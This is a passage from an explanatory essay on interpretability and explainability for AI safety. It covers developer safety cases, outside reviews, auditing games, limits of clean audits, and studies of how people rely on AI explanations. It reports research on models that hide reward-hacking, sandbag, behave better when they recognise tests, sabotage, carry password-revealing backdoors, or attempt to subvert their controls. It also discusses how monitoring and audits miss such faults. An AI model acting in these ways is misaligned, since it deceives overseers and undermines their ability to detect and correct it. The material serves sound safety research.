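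In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, engineers have to show that training discourages misaligned behaviour, that the model cannot escape its closed environment, and that monitors would catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. A colleague who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. The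 dissenting report is a sensible answer to the problem that Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod, although a colleague may hesitate to delay an expensive project.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The safeguards it describes are mostly alignment training, closed environments, blocking and monitoring. Engineers can test all of these without explaining how the model works inside. Explanation has a clearer role after something goes wrong. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to look for the root cause of serious misalignment, for example by removing part of the training and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

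Anthropic has published more of its reasoning. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. They include claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from less pervasive kinds.

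Four lines of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic rates unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, but "very unlikely" on all four together. Combining the lines this way is reasonable if they can fail independently. But if models have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, that could make both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment misleading. The report lists undetected awareness of testing among its limitations. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about separately written programs that share a mistake.

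None of the eight main claims is about a model's mechanism, but interpretability can still supply evidence, chiefly for the assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic had used it this way before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Researchers suppressed internal features that seemed to represent the thought of being in a test, and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggested that ordinary tests had made it look slightly better than it was. This use of interpretability is modest but well chosen, because it tests an assumption on which several other pieces of evidence depend.

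METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

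The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside groups closer access for audits.

METR's reading relies mainly on what Joshua Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. In *Safety Cases* (2024), they distinguish it from arguments that safeguards would stop a dangerous model, or that the model would not try to do harm even if it could. An inability argument needs no explanation of the model, because behavioural tests can measure its capabilities if it does not hide them. But the argument stops working as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,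 but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Once developers can no longer argue that their models are unable to cause serious harm, they will have to rely on safeguards or on evidence about what the models would try to do. Explanations could matter most for that evidence, because a model that behaves well in tests might do so for good or bad reasons. Yet Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. She adds that nobody has an established method for measuring whether a powerful model would undermine human control. The ventilator team could show its feature ranking to clinicians, who already knew which factors should matter, but reviewers of a frontier model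 have no comparable knowledge of what a safe model's internal features should look like.

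## Finding hidden faults in a model

Developers can also use explanations to look for faults that nobody has noticed yet. An explanation doesn't need to be as reliable here as in a safety case, because a developer can test a lead from a heat map instead of trusting the map. A false lead wastes an afternoon, but finding no leads is dangerous if she concludes from this that the model is sound.

### From a wrong reason to a repair

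One image classifier seemed good at recognising horses, but heat maps of its decisions highlighted a copyright watermark that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the watermark mattered. The classifier stopped recognising a horse when they removed the watermark from the picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the watermark onto the car's photograph.

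Debugging with explanations usually takes four steps, any of which can fail. An explanation exposes a wrong reason, and the developer forms a hypothesis about what the model relies on. She tests it by changing the input or the network, then repairs the data or the model.

An explanation may fail to expose a model's wrong reason, either because the explanation is unfaithful or because the developer looks at the wrong pictures. If one in five horse photographs has a watermark and the developer studies heat maps for five chosen at random, the chance that she sees no watermark is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

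Even if the map marks the right place, she still has to work out what it means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a heat map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as evidence for the label "young adult". The network might be responding to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile, and the map doesn't show which. The watermark was easy to interpret because everyone knows it has nothing to do with horses. Most people would find a highlighted stretch of a protein sequence much harder to interpret.

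When a language model behaves oddly, thinking of a hypothesis about the cause may be the easy part. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had found the cause using a tool that describes activations in words. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but left the responses in the original language. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases appeared. In every case, a model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60 percent of attempts. This suggests that developers mainly need help choosing between hypotheses. However, the experiment started from behaviour that someone had already noticed, so a tool might still help to find unnoticed behaviour.

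Testing a hypothesis by editing an input can mislead if the edit changes more than one thing, for example if erasing a watermark leaves a grey patch. Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their prompt edits for reasons like this. They discarded another tenth because an AI agent made the same change in its own way and did not get the same result.

The usual repair is to crop out the watermarks and retrain. The new network may then learn another shortcut, such as fences, so the developer has to look again. If retraining costs too much, she can edit the network directly. Barez and colleagues' survey gives the example of a language model that reveals an administrator's password whenever a prompt begins with a secret trigger. The developer adds noise to the input until the password disappears, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings it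 back. She changes that layer's weights slightly so that the trigger produces an empty reply.

Early editing methods of this kind substantially damaged a model's other abilities. Newer ones do much less damage, according to Barez and colleagues. They also warn that a backup pathway may take over after the edit, so the developer should repeat her original test, not just check that the edited part is inactive.

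### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse classifier is a popular example of what explanations can do, but it was chosen because the method had worked. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test of whether explanations would alert an engineer to a fault she doesn't know about. The hypothetical engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

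The researchers built faulty networks on purpose. In one dataset they added the tag "MGH" to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding a cue such as these to other images produced the answer associated with it more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if no cue did so more than 10 percent of the time. The tests covered hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

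Heat maps of tagged images marked the tag when a network relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps also marked the tag when a network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, so an engineer could not tell the two apart by checking whether the map marked the tag. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

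An engineer who suspects nothing might look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that faulty and normal networks produced for the same untagged images. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak by their rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but the engineer has no normal copy of the network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations often contain a good deal of information about a network's reliance on a false cue, in forms that people cannot see. Given enough examples of faulty and normal networks, a program might learn to detect this information.

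Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible false cues. Different groups saw heat maps, influential training examples, scores for how much the network relied on a chosen concept, or no explanation. The median ratings were:

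| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

They conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, but the median ratings are a little more encouraging. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. Still, a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a hospital from installing the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model, so explanations in this study were much better at confirming a suspected fault than at making people suspect one. Concept scores also require the user to name the concept to test.

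### Auditing games

With language models, researchers worry about hidden aims as well as false cues. To study audits, they run games in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model exploited the graders' mistakes and hid that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that every team except the fourth found the model's objective.

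The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. Their success is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. An auditor who can search the data for documents about the planted objective may not need to examine the model's activations.

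In a harder game, auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. They could not do so reliably. Sparse autoencoders, probes and fuzzing, which adds noise inside a model, looked promising only when researchers tried them afterwards, knowing which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have succeeded during the game, since it helps to know what to look for, as it helped the warned participants in the dog study. The game also involved only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

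Anthropic's own auditors have done better against models that do not hide their faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Including harmless models makes the test more realistic, because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every saboteur. But the test covered only five models, and a capable saboteur would presumably try to hide.

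### What the automated audits found

A human team cannot replay an auditing game once it knows the answer, so researchers have turned to AI auditors, which can start afresh thousands of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an early AI auditor, which ran hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues used this approach to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, in one of two ways. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each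 tool, making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Its results with some of the added tools were:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
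| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening the auditor chose, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used behavioural testing. Asking a model to write the user's next message can work because training against confession mainly affects what the model writes as an assistant. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to invent users, they said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. None of the tools that use activations helped with this behaviour.

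Those tools did help with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One such model was hiding its opposition to AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, because features about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the activation tools lowered the average success rate by three to four percentage points.

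Part of the trouble was that the agent made poor use of the tools' output. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder's output included features about the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and never tested for cheating. The honesty steering sometimes produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, so these results may understate how useful the tools are.

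The prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues makes that explanation less convincing, because the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from the tools there either. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, also without success. The test involved predicting the effect of an edit rather than finding a planted fault, so it does not contradict the audits in which the same kinds of tool helped.

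Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the results differ. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an auditor can often find the word by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Behaviour that arises in ordinary training usually depends on something in the prompt, such as a misleading name in code, so there is no out-of-place concept for the auditor to find. Tests with planted faults may therefore overstate how well these tools find real ones.

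Planted faults can also make behavioural testing look more effective than it is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. An auditor without access to a model's internals succeeded more often when the model's outputs mentioned its bias more often (correlation 0.79). The same auditor may do badly on a model whose outputs never mention its fault. Interpretability would be most useful for such a model, but the activation tools did not help with the AuditBench models that had the stronger training against confession, which were closer to this case.

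### Why a clean audit proves little

One good example is enough to show that a model has a fault, but investigators can conclude that it has none only if they know their search would have found any that were there.

Barez and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose researchers announce that they found no circuit for deception, but they examined only 30 percent of the model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70 percent. How much the announcement should reassure anyone can be worked out if we assume that the fault is equally likely to be anywhere and that the researchers would recognise it on sight. Let p be the probability of a fault before the search and c the share of computations examined. The probability that remains after a clean result is

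p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 10 percent and c is 30 percent, this comes to about 7 percent, so the researchers have learned something, but much less than "no deception circuit" suggests.

In practice, the assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Researchers usually examine the most suspicious parts first, which makes finding no fault more informative. But they may also see a fault and not recognise it. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that studies the thousand features whose descriptions sound most malicious and finds that none contributes to deception, while features with harmless descriptions do. Nobody can currently measure what share of a large model's computations an analysis covers, so the 30 percent is also hypothetical.

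Another gap arises when researchers study a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately while computing them differently. If it does, the absence of a deception circuit in the stand-in is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they searched, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 percent of attribution scores.

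The same formula applies to behavioural audits if c is the chance that an audit finds an existing fault. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. If a real fault were that hard to find, a clean audit would lower the estimated probability of a fault only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. On the easiest group, the best tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time. A clean audit at that success rate would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent, but nobody knows which group a real fault would resemble.

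Even these figures overstate the agent's ability to find hidden faults, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent starts with that information. It always makes ten guesses and never has to decide whether a model is clean. It may therefore be good at guessing what the planted behaviour is but poor at judging whether a model has one.

### Does safety require understanding?

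The results so far can support different research programmes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgent interpretability research in April 2025. He expected AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable for people not to know how such systems work. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. His best argument is that a deceptive model would behave well whenever it expected to be observed, so observing its behaviour could never show whether it was deceptive.

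That is a strong reason to want such a scan, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one in time. As of the end of 2026, the tools miss many of the faults that researchers plant to test them. Barez and colleagues add that heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. Amodei could fairly answer that slow progress is a reason to work harder on interpretability, or to slow down model development.

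Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious aim of understanding networks completely. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to stepping through it line by line. Two models can behave identically in every test for different reasons, and we would need to understand their mechanisms to tell which will keep behaving well in a new situation. The partial-coverage argument supports his aim, since only a nearly complete account of a network could show that a fault is absent.

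The main difficulty is the time and computing needed to explain a model. Researchers took nearly two years to partly explain even the tiny networks that combine rearrangements. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of interpretable stand-in for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors, and the leading models are far larger. Gao's team has responded by training networks in which most of the weights are zero, so their circuits are small enough to follow. These networks need much more computing to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability, so the method has so far been more useful for studying small models than for replacing large ones.

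Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind used to pursue an aim close to Gao's. In late 2025 they proposed a more pragmatic programme, in which researchers choose a safety problem, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its stated reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed features related to testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it produced the kind of result they have in mind, because it answered a practical question without a full account of the model. The programme also gives researchers a way to discover that a method is useless, which explainability has often lacked.

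The weakness of this approach is that a tool's success on a measurable task may not make it useful in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on quick tests of whether the output contained relevant information, yet some tools that did well on those tests did not help the auditing agent. Gao's supporters could also argue that a method chosen for its success on today's models may fail on one that hides its aims better. That worry is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the ambitious programme would do better against such a model.

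Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They pointed to more than a decade of work with few practical results, and compared neural networks to weather systems and brains, which nobody can reduce to a short list of parts. Meteorologists make good forecasts without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns spread across the whole network and learn to read and control them.

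They are probably right that no short explanation of a large language model exists. But a developer does not need one to find out that a classifier relies on a watermark, or that a model reacts badly to a misleading name. Their comparison with the weather also fits a deceptive model poorly, because such a model can behave differently when it is being observed, and the weather does not. They do want researchers to look inside models, but they object to the level of detail at which most of the field works.

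Doubts about explainability as a long-term safety method predate all of these essays. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that interpretability was driving much of the growth in safety research, but warned that a system could produce plausible explanations that were harmfully wrong. They thought giving machines the right goals was more important in the long run.

Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need to understand a model whose safety they could guarantee in some other way. The answer is mostly no for the emergency brake in an earlier section, because an independent radar can stop the car. A language model that conceals its aims has no such independent safeguard. Researchers have used a model's activations to detect some planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests missed, which is the best reason to keep studying models' internals. However, Karvonen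 and colleagues point out that interpretability is most valuable where no other method can check its answers, which is also where it is hardest to know how far to trust them.

### What outside assessors use

Outside assessors have to work with whatever access a developer gives them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model and read its unedited stated reasoning, but OpenAI did not give it access to the model's activations. OpenAI also answered questions about its practices, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication.

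Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before release, and much of the risk depends on details of procedure that outsiders cannot see, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo wants assessors to have the same access as employees.

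In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to something less than this with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable. He also points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

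Goodfire's main business is interpretability, and it made the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues used in AuditBench. Transluce builds tools for understanding AI systems, but at OpenAI it will assess tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is a sensible place to start, because a clean result means little if the test would have missed the fault.

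In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports that it has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. They will look at whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question is the closest to explainability. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors combine behavioural tests with probes and automated agents rather than rely on any one of them.

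Neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's was due to finish before late December 2026, so it is too early to say what closer access reveals. Apollo secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. If it reports finding no subversion, readers will need to know what it could not examine.

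## Explanations for people who oversee a system

An auditor may have weeks to investigate a model, but a doctor or driver who oversees one in use has to judge each output in minutes or seconds. An explanation is supposed to help them judge whether the reasons for a recommendation hold, and override it if they don't. Suppose the ventilator network recommends removing a patient's breathing tube, and the explanation shows that it relied mainly on a score for alertness. The doctor knows that a nurse entered another patient's score by mistake, so she leaves the tube in.

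Lawmakers who require human oversight rely on this chain, but any step can fail. The explanation may be unfaithful, or the doctor may be too busy to read it. The reasons may also look sensible when the recommendation is wrong, because a model often uses the same features whether it is right or wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines as the ability to accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. It can be measured by the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of incorrect advice that they reject. Asking people what they think of explanations is a poor substitute for measuring these rates. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88 percent agreed that it is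 important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

An explanation can raise acceptance without making anyone safer. Suppose the ventilator network recommends removing the tube from 100 patients, of whom 80 are ready. An explanation makes the doctors more willing to follow the network, whether or not it is right:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
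|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Tubes left in too long | 16 | 12 |
| Tubes removed too early | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The doctors make 76 correct decisions with or without the explanation. With it, four fewer patients stay on the ventilator too long, but four more have the tube removed too early. If early removal is the more dangerous mistake, the explanation has made the ward less safe without changing the doctors' accuracy.

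To generalise, let q be the share of advice that is correct, A the rise in acceptance of correct advice, and W the rise in acceptance of wrong advice. Let k be how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject correct advice. The explanation reduces harm only if

q × A > k × (1 − q) × W

On this ward, A is 5 percentage points and W is 20, so the two sides are equal when k is 1. If the network were right 95 percent of the time, the same explanation would reduce harm as long as early removal was less than 4.75 times as bad as late removal. So it can be worthwhile to make people trust a very accurate model more, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

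### Experiments before language models

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one, workers trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made the workers defer to the AI more often would have raised their scores.

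Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88 percent of the time.

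Explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so losses when it was wrong offset gains when it was right. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that people often ignore explanations because checking one takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

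The path reduced overreliance compared with the bare suggestion in the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, but not in small and medium ones, because following a path through the largest mazes was much easier than solving them. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and did not help. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

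Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. People added most when they were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent, but together they were right 90 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

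### Explanations written by language models

Most of those experiments used models that gave little more than an answer. A language model usually adds a fluent argument for its answer, but that argument may have little to do with how the model reached it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, together with a model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they expected participants to understand but not to be able to solve. They showed each of five groups of 25 people four correct and four wrong answers. The shares of answers that people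 accepted were:

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
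| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's stated reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In both studies, one-sided explanations led people to accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. If the figures from Kim and colleagues held for a model that was right 90 percent of the time, its explanations would reduce harm as long as accepting a wrong answer was no more than about 21 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. For a model that was right only half the time, as in the experiment, the limit would be about 2.4 times.

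Sources and two-sided arguments improved both rates. But the sources Kim and colleagues supplied were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Contradictions within an explanation also helped participants notice errors. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. If a model learned to write more consistent explanations without becoming more accurate, people would lose this clue.

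Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but in their own data it did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. The benefit of two-sided arguments is also uncertain, since it amounts to about seven wrong answers in a hundred. Participants found one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. People's feeling that they understand a model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people who agreed with a model's answer tended to trust it even when its stated reasoning was flawed.

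*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The study again used LSAT questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 answered six out of ten correctly. People who saw only the model's answers accepted 62.5 percent of the correct ones. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer 27.5 percent of the time. When people also saw its explanations, these rates rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, above the model's 60 percent.

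Each group had only 20 people, and participants still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers used visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The results probably differ because people can compare a verbal argument with the wording of an LSAT question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check.

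Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the work. It covers 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The second difference was 0.35 standard deviations, based on the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This finding is exploratory, and it relies on the comparison that Bansal and colleagues criticised, in which people can improve just by deferring to a stronger AI.

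### Clinicians

Experts might benefit more from explanations, because they can compare the reasons with what they know. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations gave little or no protection, but they did not cause the harm, although Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point drop as evidence that transparency can backfire.

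*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4's explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients. Radiologists who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations help physicians catch the model's errors.

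Their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80 percent of diagnoses right instead of 75 percent. On cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time, with or without the reasoning. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, so the reasoning may have helped in some way, but probably not by exposing errors.

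A third group received a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, a format that resembles ordinary clinical practice. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it between 63 and 80 percent of the time. Arguments for and against a diagnosis had encouraged doubt, so an explanation that mentions alternatives may not help unless it also gives reasons to doubt the main answer.

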